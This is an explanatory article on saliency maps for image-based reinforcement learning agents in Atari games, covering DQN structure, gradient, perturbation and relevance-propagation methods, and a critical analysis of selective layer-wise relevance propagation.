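# Selective saliency maps for deep reinforcement learning agents that act from images

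## Agents that act from images, and what a saliency map shows

A saliency map is a heatmap over an input image that scores how much each part of the image influenced a neural network's output, with the brightest areas scoring highest. Researchers developed the technique for image classifiers, which take one picture and return one label. Around 2016 they began applying it to agents that act from images. These programs repeatedly observe an image of their environment and choose an action. An agent that plays a video game makes thousands of choices in a single game, and each choice affects the situations that follow. Nobody can read a detailed heatmap for every choice, so several research groups have worked on selective maps, which highlight a few regions and leave the rest blank.

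### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, without giving it the correct actions. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time.

Breakout, a game for the Atari 2600 console, illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The state is the situation at a given moment, made up of the positions of the paddle and the ball, the ball's direction, and the bricks that remain. The agent has four actions: move left, move right, launch the ball, and do nothing. The reward is the change in the score, which rises when a brick breaks. An episode is one run from start to end, which here is one game. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state.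 Some policies specify a single action, while others give each action a probability, and the agent draws an action at random according to those probabilities.

Rewards in Breakout often arrive well after the action that earned them. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) describes how strong agents repeatedly aim the ball at one part of the wall until it opens a tunnel. The ball then bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, breaking bricks in quick succession. The early shots at the tunnel earn little by themselves. A long-horizon policy is one whose actions serve rewards that may be many steps away.

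The agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Greydanus and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its full value.

Many agents choose their actions by estimating this sum. The Q-value, written Q(s,a), is the estimated total of discounted future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The state value V(s) is the average of the Q-values in that state, weighted by the probability that the policy gives each action. Subtracting it from a Q-value leaves the advantage A(s,a), which measures how much better or worse the action is than that average. Hence

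Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ball is falling to the left of the paddle and that the four Q-values are 6 for left, 4 for right, and 5 each for launching and doing nothing. For a policy that picks all four equally often, the state value is 5 and the advantages are +1, −1, 0 and 0. If a tunnel had already opened in the wall, all four Q-values might be ten points higher, yet moving left would still be the best choice by the same margin. (For an agent that always takes its best action, the weighted average is simply the highest Q-value, so the best action has an advantage of zero and the rest fall below it. The ranking stays the same.)

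The two parts can differ greatly in size. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) measured both in an agent trained to play Seaquest, a submarine game. The state value averaged about 15, and the gap between the best and second-best actions averaged about 0.04. Since nearly all of a Q-value can come from the situation, a heatmap of what influences it may show little about why the agent preferred one action to another.

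### The deep Q-network

A screen has far too many possible configurations for a table of Q-values, so a neural network estimates the Q-values instead. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which has a separate output for each action and so produces all the Q-values of a state in one pass. The first version had two convolutional layers. Mnih and colleagues published a larger version in 2015, which became the standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) restates the larger network's sizes.

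The raw Atari picture measures 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. A preprocessing step turns it into a grey-scale image of 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four such images. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that the images are stacked because a single frame cannot show which way the ball is travelling. In the setup of van Hasselt and colleagues, the agent repeats each chosen action for four frames.

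The next three layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides filters, which are small grids of learned weights, across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. The stride is the number of pixels a filter moves between positions. Two fully connected layers follow, in which every unit receives every value from the previous layer. The network replaces negative values with zero after each layer except the last.

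| Layer | Operation | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Four grey-scale frames | 84 × 84 × 4 |
| First convolution | 32 filters of 8 × 8, stride 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 |
| Second convolution | 64 filters of 4 × 4, stride 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 |
| Third convolution | 64 filters of 3 × 3, stride 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 |
| First fully connected layer | 512 units | 512 |
| Output layer, fully connected | One unit per action | 4 in Breakout |

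The agent takes the action with the largest output, except for occasional random moves for exploration. The network for Breakout has about 1.7 million weights, roughly 95% of them in the first fully connected layer. Each of the 7 × 7 positions after the third convolution depends on a patch of 36 × 36 input pixels, and the fully connected layers combine all the positions. Inspecting the weights does not show which part of the screen led to a decision.

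Training compares the network's Q-value for the action taken with a target, which is the reward that followed plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. It then changes the weights to shrink the difference. The network learns in part from its own estimates for later states, and its outputs are forecasts of score.

Wang and colleagues' dueling variant keeps the convolutional layers but splits the rest of the network into two streams, one that outputs the state value and one that outputs an advantage for every action. A final step combines them into Q-values, so the network can replace an ordinary DQN without a new training algorithm.

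### Three ways to compute a saliency map

Gradient methods compute the derivative of an output with respect to each pixel, which measures how strongly the output would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used this derivative to make maps for the individual classes of an image classifier. The method takes little computation because one backward pass through the network yields the whole map, but the maps tend to be hard to read. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (Dao and Lee, 2020) names noise as the disadvantage of saliency maps in general. According to Greydanus and colleagues, gradients cause trouble because the tiny changes they describe usually lead away from anything that looks like a real image.

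A perturbation method alters part of the image and measures how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The method doesn't need access to the network's internals, but it needs one extra pass per position, and its results depend on the size and content of the patch, which have nothing to do with the network. Selvaraju and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 pixels a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. A grey square also adds edges and colour to the image, and Greydanus and colleagues point out that it might make a classifier more confident that the image shows an elephant.

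Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output value backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that produced it, until every pixel has a share. Its variants use different rules for dividing the value.

Gradients, perturbation and relevance propagation measure different things, as a toy example shows. A network outputs three times the brightness of pixel A plus the brightness of pixel B. If A is 1 and B is 6, the output is 9. The gradient is 3 for A and 1 for B, so a gradient map would highlight A. Blacking out A lowers the output by 3, and blacking out B lowers it by 6. Relevance propagation divides the 9 into 3 for A and 6 for B. Perturbation and relevance maps would therefore both highlight B. All three maps are correct, because the gradient measures sensitivity to a small change and the other two methods measure how much the present brightness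 contributes. In a deep network, where the effect of one pixel depends on many others, perturbation and relevance propagation can also disagree with each other.

A saliency map can show which parts of an image a network relies on, which is easiest to see in a classifier. *Right whale recognition using convolutional neural networks* (2016) describes a network that recognises right whales in photographs. The researchers expected it to rely on callosities, patches of rough skin whose pattern distinguishes the whales. To check, they blacked out each small square of a photograph in turn and took the difference in the probability that the network gave to the correct answer as the importance of that square. The resulting heatmap showed that the network relied partly on the callosities and partly on the water and splashes around the animal. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this, and a network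 that depends on splashes may well fail on the same whale in a calm sea.

### From classifiers to game-playing agents

Most work on saliency maps for agents uses Atari games, where a person can usually tell which things on the screen should matter. Six of these games appear repeatedly. The action counts come from Wang and colleagues.

| Game | The player's aim | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Break the bricks without letting the ball drop past the paddle | 4 |
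| Enduro | Overtake a set number of cars each day without crashing into them | 9 |
| Space Invaders | Shoot the descending aliens and dodge their fire | 6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Eat all the dots in a maze while avoiding the ghosts | 9 |
| Amidar | Travel along the lines of a grid to fill in its boxes while avoiding pursuers | 10 |
| Frostbite | Jump between ice floes to build an igloo, then enter it before the cold wins | 18 |

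The first saliency maps for agents were gradient maps taken directly from classifiers. In a 2016 conference paper on dueling networks, Wang and colleagues computed one map for the state value (V) and another for the advantage (A) of the best action in Enduro. The value map marked the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. The advantage map was almost empty on an open road but marked a car immediately in front. This fits the split between V and A, though the published picture covers only two moments of one game. Zahavy and colleagues also used gradient maps on Atari agents in 2016, and *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) applied them to a first-person shooter, where the bright areas lay around the monster the agent had to shoot.

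Greydanus and colleagues found gradient maps of agents generally poor and turned to perturbation in 2018. They blurred a small area of the frame instead of covering it with a grey square, because blurring removes detail without adding hard edges. Their agents were actor-critic agents rather than DQNs. An actor-critic network has one set of outputs for the action probabilities (the actor) and one output for the state value (the critic), so each frame yielded two maps. The study covered Pong and all the games in the table except Amidar. To examine the agents that beat human scores, the researchers made saliency videos of three episodes, each 2,000 frames long.

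By 2019, researchers were using a wider range of methods to make saliency maps for agents. Joo and Kim applied Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the features a convolutional layer has detected, to an actor-critic agent. Mott and colleagues and Nikulin and colleagues built attention modules into their agents. These modules weight regions of the image during the decision, and the weights can serve as a saliency map. Huber and colleagues, also in 2019, adapted relevance propagation to agents, explicitly aiming to highlight less of the image.

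Recent surveys of explainable reinforcement learning treat saliency maps as an established but limited method. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, place methods that find important features of an observation in one of four categories, beside methods that find critical moments, influential training data, or policies that people can read directly. They add that feature-level methods often explain low-level features but not higher-level decision-making. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which first circulated in 2025, covers 238 papers through 2024, of which 32, or about 13%, produce saliency maps. Saliency maps are the most common way in these papers to show which features mattered for an action, accounting for 32 of the 54 papers that attempt it. Fifteen of the 32 use attention, ten use perturbation and seven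 use gradients. Saulières has no separate category for relevance propagation and places the work of Huber and colleagues under attention.

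## Why one heatmap per decision becomes unwieldy over a long episode

An image classifier's label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so a heatmap for that picture can be interpreted by itself. An agent's action changes the images that follow, and the effects of several actions can combine much later. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) drew this contrast in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They also noted that people use a classifier's heatmap to see which pixels mattered to one label, but often use an agent's heatmaps to assess its behaviour over many frames.

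A separate heatmap for every decision is a poor way to assess an agent's behaviour. The number of maps grows with the length of the episode, and a single map may highlight most of the screen. The Q-value behind a map may also depend far more on the situation than on the action, and the reason for an action may lie outside the displayed frame.

Selective LRP, which keeps only the strongest contributions to an output, dates from 2019. In *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Huber, Schiller and André based their case for it on the needs of people without a background in machine learning, not on the length of an episode. Atrey and colleagues and several later groups developed the argument based on long sequences of decisions.

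### The number of maps

Suppose that a game lasts five minutes and runs at 60 frames a second. An agent that repeats each action for four frames makes 15 decisions a second, or 4,500 in the whole game. A deep Q-network receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 values for each decision, and a saliency map gives every one of them a score:

4,500 × 28,224 ≈ 127 million scores.

This total counts most pixels four times, because successive inputs share three of their four frames. Merging the four frames into one picture per decision reduces the total to about 32 million, but still leaves 4,500 pictures. Studying each for ten seconds would take twelve and a half hours.

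A long episode produces too many heatmaps to study one by one, though people can still watch them as a video, as Greydanus and colleagues did. Viewers may well notice that a bright patch follows the ball throughout the game. But at 15 maps a second, each map stays on the screen for about 67 milliseconds, which is too short to work out why the agent moved left at that moment. The amount of data is not itself the obstacle, since the game's own picture contains about 605 million pixels over a five-minute episode and people watch it without difficulty.

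Computing the maps also takes time. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, timed five perturbation methods on a single graphics card. For their main comparison, they allowed at most about three seconds per map, which would add up to 3.75 hours for the five-minute game. Finer maps take longer. Blurring circles with a radius of one pixel took nearly 23 seconds per map, or more than 28 hours for the game. A radius of ten pixels took 0.3 seconds, or about 23 minutes for the game, but produced much coarser maps. Computing time is a drawback but doesn't rule out making a map for every decision, since newer hardware would shorten all these times, and gradient methods and relevance propagation need only one backward pass.

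Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) report in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most studies show a few isolated frames from a trained agent and leave a person to interpret its strategy. Beylier and colleagues warn that this invites confirmation bias and stories made up after the fact. The risk grows with the length of the episode, since a researcher with 4,500 maps to choose from can probably find one to fit almost any account of the agent. Huber and colleagues had an algorithm pick the game states for the example maps in their benchmark to prevent cherry-picking.

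### Maps that highlight nearly everything

Even one map can be hard to read. Under the z+-rule, relevance propagation divides the output among all the inputs that raised it. When Huber and colleagues (2019) applied the rule to an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, the map marked nearly all the objects in the game. They also cite an earlier finding by Weitz and colleagues that ordinary saliency maps are too fine-grained for people to pick out the relevant features easily.

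Their main support for showing less is *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which reviews research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. Miller concludes that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and instead select one or two causes from a list that may be endless.

One of his examples is a story from a psychology experiment by Kahneman and Tversky. A Mr. Jones drives home, goes through a yellow light and dies when a truck driven by a teenager under the influence of drugs hits his car. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but its causal chain contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine they were in Mr. Jones's family and to complete a sentence beginning "if only". Those who had read that he took an unusual route tended to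 wish he had not taken it. Those who had read that he took his normal route but left early more often wished he had left at the usual time. People picked out whatever was abnormal about that day, even though the accident was the same in both versions.

According to Miller, people favour recent causes over distant ones, abnormal conditions over normal ones, and intentional acts over accidents. They also look for what separates the event from an alternative they have in mind, which Miller calls the foil. Faulty seals better explain the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger than oxygen in the atmosphere does, because every shuttle launch has oxygen and most do not have faulty seals.

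This research supports leaving some causes out of an explanation, but not choosing them by how weak they are. Oxygen was as necessary to the explosion as the seals were. In Breakout, the remaining bricks might contribute more to the Q-value than the ball does, yet a player who asks why the paddle moved left wants to hear that the ball was falling on the left. An experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, which Miller also reviews, shows the same distinction. People who described a set of robots mentioned significantly more features overall, while people who explained why a robot belonged to a category concentrated on the features that set it apart. A map that keeps only the largest contributions follows Miller in being short, but it selects them by size, whereas people select what distinguishes one case from another. The studies in his review also did not test heatmaps.

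### What a filter can hide

A developer looking for faults may prefer the crowded map. Huber and colleagues write in the 2019 paper that the full Ms. Pac-Man map might help improve the agent, which matters because agents of this type play that game worse than the average person.

The areas a saliency map leaves blank can be as informative as those it highlights. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Ms. Pac-Man agent studied by Greydanus and colleagues that kept failing to avoid the ghosts. Its saliency maps did not mark the ghosts, which suggested that the network was making little use of them. A selective map would be weaker evidence for that conclusion, because an unmarked ghost might have fallen below the cut-off.

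The 2019 paper gives an example of this danger. In Space Invaders, the player can shelter from enemy fire behind three obstacles. The map made with the z+-rule highlighted all three, while the selective map of the same frame left them blank. Huber and colleagues concluded from the blank areas that the agent was not paying attention to the obstacles, and hypothesized that the best strategy does not need them. The fuller map attributed part of the output to the obstacles, which is a reason to doubt this reading.

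A simpler filter, which keeps only the 42 highest scores from the z+-rule, can work for one game but remove something essential in another. When the same researchers tried it, the result for Space Invaders resembled their selective map, but the result for Ms. Pac-Man no longer highlighted the player's position.

### Q-values that mostly describe the situation

Suppose a state has a value of 50 and the chosen action has an advantage of 0.5, which gives a Q-value of 50.5. If a map divides this Q-value among the pixels, about 99% of the total score (50/50.5) reflects how good the state is, and only about 1% reflects the choice of action.

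Perturbation methods can also highlight regions that don't affect which action the agent chooses. If covering the score display lowers the Q-value of every action by 10, the chosen action's Q-value falls from 50.5 to 40.5, and the map highlights the display. But the agent would still choose the same action, because the Q-values of the alternatives fall by the same amount. In the 2021 benchmark by Huber and colleagues, most of the methods regularly highlighted the score display.

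The figures of 50 and 0.5 are invented, but Wang and colleagues measured an even greater imbalance in their Seaquest agent. The proportion can also change within a game. Huber and colleagues observed Q-values of around 1 in some states and around 50 in others for the same Ms. Pac-Man agent. An advantage of 0.5 would make up half of the lower value but only 1% of the higher one. Two maps from the same game can therefore look alike even though one mostly concerns the situation and the other concerns the situation and the action equally.

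Looking further ahead makes the imbalance worse. Imagine an agent that can earn one point at every step for ever. With discount factor γ, the value of its situation is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. An action that wastes one step earns nothing now and delays everything else by a step, so its Q-value is γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 in the first case and 99 in the second. The wasted step costs one point either way. But that point is a tenth of the value for the short-sighted agent and a hundredth for the far-sighted one.

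This difficulty affects agents that choose actions by their Q-values. An actor-critic agent's action probabilities do not include the value of the situation, and a classifier has no such value. For agents that use Q-values, researchers have devised action-specific scores, which compare the chosen action with the alternatives.

### Reasons outside the frame

Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the problem of delay with a small grid world. The agent must pick up a key of any colour and then open the lock of the same colour. Stepping on an ice square carries a small chance of a large penalty. A user asks why the agent moved right. The agent may have picked up the blue key some time ago and now need to reach the blue lock. It may be pursuing a goal many steps away. Or it may be willing to risk crossing the ice because it puts speed before safety. A heatmap of the current frame could mark the lock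 or the ice, but it could not show the earlier event, the plan or the preference.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) observe in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* that methods for interpreting machine-learning models concentrate on one-shot decisions, so they do not fully cover an agent that acts repeatedly, collects rewards and changes its surroundings. Saulières places saliency maps among the methods that explain a single action.

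Earlier events are a smaller problem for some agents than the grid world suggests. A standard deep Q-network has no memory beyond its four input frames, which cover about a quarter of a second at 15 decisions a second. If those frames do not show which key the agent is carrying, the network cannot use that information when choosing to move right. A map of all four frames therefore covers the network's entire input.

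A recurrent network is different because it passes an internal summary of the past from each step to the next. This summary is a second input that a heatmap of the image does not cover. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) reports that networks with memory can wrongly assign value to irrelevant history, which can then corrupt the agent's policy. A heatmap of the current frame alone would not reveal this fault.

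A saliency map cannot identify which future rewards an agent expects, whether or not the agent has memory. If the agent has learned to forecast rewards, its network computes the forecast from the present input, so a map can mark only the pixels that raised or lowered the total. With a discount factor of 0.99, a Q-value of about 3.7 could stand for 3.7 points now or for 10 points in 100 steps. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) criticise both Q-values and state values because a single number hides which rewards the agent expects and when.

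Sometimes the screen shows where a later reward will come from. While the Breakout agent of Greydanus and colleagues was opening a tunnel, the maps highlighted the top of the wall, where the agent would later score. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel in tests of their own agent, the highlighting did not follow it, so such highlighting may not be evidence of a plan. In other games the source of the reward is not on the screen, as with the next wave of aliens in Space Invaders.

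A longer episode produces more heatmaps, but the discount factor limits how far ahead the rewards that explain an action can be. At 15 decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 30 seconds away is 450 steps off and counts for about 1% of its full value. Rewards later than that hardly affect the agent's choice, whether the game lasts five minutes or an hour.

A better way of drawing the map would not solve the problem. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved that no general method can recover the outcome a traditionally trained agent intends after training is over. The information has to be collected during training. They developed methods for doing this with several kinds of Q-value agent and proved that the resulting explanations agree with the Q-values the agent has learned.

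Towers and colleagues have the agent predict each of the next N rewards, so a researcher can estimate when the agent expects a reward, how large it will be and how confident the agent is of receiving it. The method can also measure how the importance of an input feature varies over those future steps. This recovers much of the information missing from a single Q-value, but it requires modifying the agent. Drawing the results as heatmaps would also increase the number of maps, because each decision would have a series of them instead of one.

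### Four kinds of selection

"Selective" can refer to several different ways of showing less, and each eases a different difficulty.

| What the researcher selects | What drops out | What becomes easier | What stays difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | Weaker contributions within a frame | Reading a crowded map | There are as many maps as before, and a blank area is ambiguous |
| Influences on the chosen action | Whatever raises or lowers all actions together | Telling the choice apart from the situation | There are as many maps as before |
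| Whole objects | Differences between the pixels of one object | Comparing and averaging maps across frames | Someone must define the objects |
| Moments | Most of the decisions in the episode | Getting through a long game | Each remaining map is as crowded as before |

Selecting regions within each map doesn't reduce the number of maps in a game. If it cut the time needed to study a map from ten seconds to two, studying all 4,500 would still take two and a half hours. Researchers can combine selective maps with a strategy summary, a short set of clips chosen to show how an agent behaves, as Huber and colleagues did in 2021 using selective LRP maps.

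None of the four fully deals with the delay between an action and its reward. A clip comes closest, because it can continue until the reward arrives and show what followed the action. But the clip would look the same if the reward had come by luck or the agent had acted for some other reason.

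## Keeping only the strongest contributions: selective layer-wise relevance propagation

Selective layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlights less of each frame by dropping most of the paths inside the network as it traces the output value back to the pixels. It drops them before any score reaches the image, whereas a filter discards low scores from a finished map. Huber and colleagues built it in 2019 by replacing one rule of ordinary LRP in the middle of the network and leaving the other steps unchanged.

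### Dividing an output among its inputs

Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 as a general scheme that many algorithms can implement. It applies to any network that maps an image to a number through a series of layers. For a deep Q-network, that number is the Q-value of the action being explained.

LRP gives every neuron a relevance, written R, which measures how much the neuron contributed to the output. The relevance of the output neuron is the Q-value itself. Each neuron k then passes shares of its relevance back to the neurons that feed it. The share that goes from k to an input neuron j is a message, written Rⱼ←ₖ. A neuron must pass on exactly the relevance it has:

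Rₖ = Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ, summed over all the inputs j of neuron k.

The relevance of an input neuron is the sum of the messages that reach it:

Rⱼ = Σₖ Rⱼ←ₖ, summed over all the neurons k that j feeds.

Adding up a whole layer then gives

Σₖ Rₖ = Σₖ Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ = Σⱼ Σₖ Rⱼ←ₖ = Σⱼ Rⱼ.

The total is therefore the same in every layer, a property called conservation. If the Q-value is 8, the pixel scores add up to 8, so the map divides the Q-value among the pixels.

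Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided. A rule that gave everything to the weakest input would also conserve the total, so the accuracy of a map depends on the choice of messages. Huber and colleagues also value conservation because the total reflects the certainty of the prediction. That reasoning fits a classifier, whose output rises with its confidence, better than a Q-network, whose output is a forecast of score. In Ms. Pac-Man, a higher total may only mean that many points are within reach.

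The z+-rule is one choice of messages. A neuron multiplies the activation aⱼ of each input by a weight wⱼₖ, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. The rule ignores the bias and the replacement step and takes each product, zⱼₖ = wⱼₖaⱼ, as the contribution of input j. It then sets negative contributions to zero, because the aim is to find the evidence in favour of the output, and divides the relevance in proportion to the rest:

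Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ × zⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁺, where z⁺ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that a neuron has a relevance of 10 and that its four inputs contribute 5, 3, 2 and −4. The z+-rule divides the relevance among only the positive contributions, which add up to 10, so the messages are 5, 3, 2 and 0. If the −4 were included, the contributions would add up to 6, and the messages would be about 8.3, 5, 3.3 and −6.7. Both divisions conserve the relevance of 10, but only the z+-rule avoids negative scores here. The map therefore cannot show which inputs lowered the output. For example, a nearby ghost that lowers a Q-value through negative contributions may stay dark.

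### Following the largest contributor

The selective version replaces this proportional division with the argmax rule, named after the function that returns the position of the largest value:

Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ if zⱼₖ is the largest contribution to neuron k, and 0 otherwise.

Under the argmax rule, the input that contributed 5 to the neuron above receives the neuron's whole relevance of 10, and the other three receive nothing, so the total is still conserved. The z+-rule would give this input 5, as an estimate of what it contributed, so its score of 10 also includes the 5 that the other inputs would have received.

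| Contribution | Message under the z+-rule | Message under the argmax rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Mopuri and colleagues introduced the idea of following the largest contributor, tracing such neurons back through image classifiers to mark positions in the picture. Their marks had no scores, so Huber and colleagues added scores by combining the tracing with LRP. They expected the result to suit game-playing agents because earlier work had indicated that such agents mainly focus on whole objects, such as cars and balls. Because they chose a rule whose maps should concentrate on a few objects, a concentrated map is weak evidence that the agent itself relies on only a few.

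The argmax rule covers only two of the five steps from the output back to the pixels of a standard deep Q-network.

| Step, from the output backwards | Rule |
|---|---|
| Output to first fully connected layer | z+ |
| First fully connected layer to third convolution | z+ |
| Third convolution to second convolution | argmax |
| Second convolution to first convolution | argmax |
| First convolution to pixels | z+ |

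The design borrows from guided Grad-CAM, a method for classifiers that multiplies a coarse map of relevant areas by a fine-grained map of pixels. In the fully connected layers, the z+-rule distributes relevance to the neurons of the third convolution in proportion to their positive contributions. Each of these neurons corresponds to a region of the image, so their relevance forms a coarse map. The two argmax steps then narrow down each region.

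The last step uses the z+-rule again because it keeps the differences within the patch of the image behind each surviving neuron, and it keeps the total relevance equal to the Q-value. Using the argmax rule all the way to the pixels left only a few isolated points, and colouring each whole patch would have hidden the differences within it.

In the standard network, a neuron of the third convolution depends on a patch of 36 × 36 pixels, and the z+-rule can spread its relevance over all 1,296 of them. With the two argmax steps, its relevance goes to one neuron of the second convolution, then to one neuron of the first, and finally to a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, which is 64 pixels, or about 5% of the original patch.

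### One largest contributor for every relevant neuron

The third convolution has 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 neurons, and each one that holds relevance passes all of it to its largest contributor, so a map can contain many highlighted patches. If two neurons share the same largest contributor, their relevance adds up. From the third convolution to the first, no neuron's relevance splits, so the number of neurons holding relevance can only fall or stay the same, whereas under the z+-rule it can grow. The final map is more selective when more of the paths meet or end close together.

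Some summaries, such as Saulières's, describe a much stricter rule that selects only the neuron with the highest activation in each convolutional layer. Under that rule, every map would be a single patch of 8 × 8 pixels, but the published map for Space Invaders highlights aliens along the outline of their formation, which is far too wide for such a patch.

The description is also wrong about activation. An input with an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.1 contributes 1, while an input with an activation of 2 and a weight of 3 contributes 6. The argmax rule selects the second input, although its activation is lower. The misreading may come from the phrase "only the most relevant neurons of each convolutional layer" in the abstract of the 2019 paper, but the equation clearly makes the comparison separately among the inputs of each relevant neuron.

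The equation also implies that a tiny change in the image can make the highlighted patch jump. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its two largest contributions are 5.00 and 4.99. If a tiny change in the image lowers the larger to 4.99 and raises the smaller to 5.00, each message changes by about 0.01 at most under the z+-rule, but the argmax rule moves the whole 10 from one input to the other. If the two inputs cover different parts of the image, the highlighted patch can jump by up to 28 pixels in a frame 84 pixels wide, because a patch 8 pixels wide can shift that far inside one 36 pixels wide.

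In a video of maps, such jumps would appear as flicker even when the scene had hardly changed. This follows from the rule, but Huber and colleagues did not measure how stable their maps are from frame to frame, and independent jumps across many paths might average out.

### Dividing a Q-value between two streams

Huber and colleagues trained dueling networks, so they needed a rule for dividing the Q-value between the value stream and the advantage stream. The last step of a dueling network subtracts the average advantage over all N actions:

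Q(s,a) = V(s) + Â(s,a), where Â(s,a) = A(s,a) − (1/N) Σᵢ A(s,aᵢ).

Here Â is the centred advantage, which shows how far the output for one action lies above or below the average output of the advantage stream. Running LRP on each stream separately would start from V(s) and A(s,a), and these do not add up to the Q-value because of the subtracted average. Huber and colleagues instead treated the centred advantage as the contribution of the advantage stream and applied the logic of the z+-rule. With V⁺ and Â⁺ standing for the two values after any negative one becomes zero, the relevance of each stream is

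R_V = Q(s,a) × V⁺ / (V⁺ + Â⁺)

R_A = Q(s,a) × Â⁺ / (V⁺ + Â⁺).

Three cases show how the formulas behave.

| State value | Centred advantage | Q-value | Relevance of the value stream | Relevance of the advantage stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| −3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −3 | −2 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

With a state value of 6 and an advantage of 2, each stream simply receives its own value.

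With a state value of −3 and an advantage of 2, the value stream receives no relevance and the advantage stream receives the whole Q-value of −1. Relevance is conserved, but it is negative even though the advantage raised the action's Q-value. The later steps divide this −1 into shares without reversing its sign, so the pixels that did most to raise the advantage get the lowest scores in the map. Huber and colleagues list the absence of negative scores as a benefit of LRP, but for a dueling network the formulas guarantee it only when the Q-value is not negative.

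When both values are negative, the formulas would divide zero by zero. The researchers propagated nothing in this case, reasoning that there is no evidence for the action. The map is then blank, and conservation fails because its scores add up to 0 while the Q-value is −5.

Neither problem has to arise often. An agent's best action always has an advantage at least equal to the average, so its centred advantage cannot be negative. The map can be blank only when someone asks about a different action, such as a random exploratory move. The best action can have negative relevance only if the agent expects to lose more points than it gains.

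The maps show relevance from the value stream in red and relevance from the advantage stream in green, so a viewer can tell the two apart. But one color can be much harder to see than the other. For an agent like the one Wang and colleagues measured in Seaquest, nearly all the relevance would be red, and the green would need a separate scale to be visible.

### Three games, one frame each

Huber and colleagues trained an agent on each of Enduro, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man with OpenAI Baselines, a public collection of reinforcement-learning programs. For each game, they published one frame with a map from the z+-rule and a map from the argmax rule.

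In the Enduro comparison, which concerned the advantage, the z+-rule marked the cars but also the edge of the road, which the researchers considered unimportant at that moment. The argmax rule marked only the cars in front of the player. Wang and colleagues had earlier found the same area with a gradient map, though that map was too coarse to pick out single cars. This agreement gives the argmax result some support, but the gradient map came from a different agent in similar situations, not from the same network and frame. No one independently established that the edge of the road was irrelevant to the agent, which could need it to follow the road.

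In Space Invaders, the z+-rule highlighted most of the aliens. The argmax rule highlighted only those on the outline of the formation, which makes sense because the player's shots cannot reach the ones behind them. It also left out the obstacles, so Huber and colleagues hypothesized that the best strategy does not need them. They made this conditional on how well the agent plays, and presented it as an example of what a person might learn from an agent.

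The argmax rule can remove an obstacle that matters. In an invented example, three neurons each have a relevance of 7. A different alien contributes 4 to each neuron, and the same part of one obstacle contributes 3 to each.

| Source | Total under the z+-rule | Total under the argmax rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alien A | 4 | 7 |
| Alien B | 4 | 7 |
| Alien C | 4 | 7 |
| Obstacle | 9 | 0 |

The obstacle receives the most total relevance under the z+-rule but none under the argmax rule, because it always makes the second-largest contribution. The argmax rule keeps only the strongest contribution to each neuron, which may not be the strongest contribution to the decision. There is no evidence that this happened in the published frame, but it could explain a blank obstacle. Removing the obstacles from the game and checking whether the agent played differently would have tested the hypothesis more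 directly, but the paper does not report such a test.

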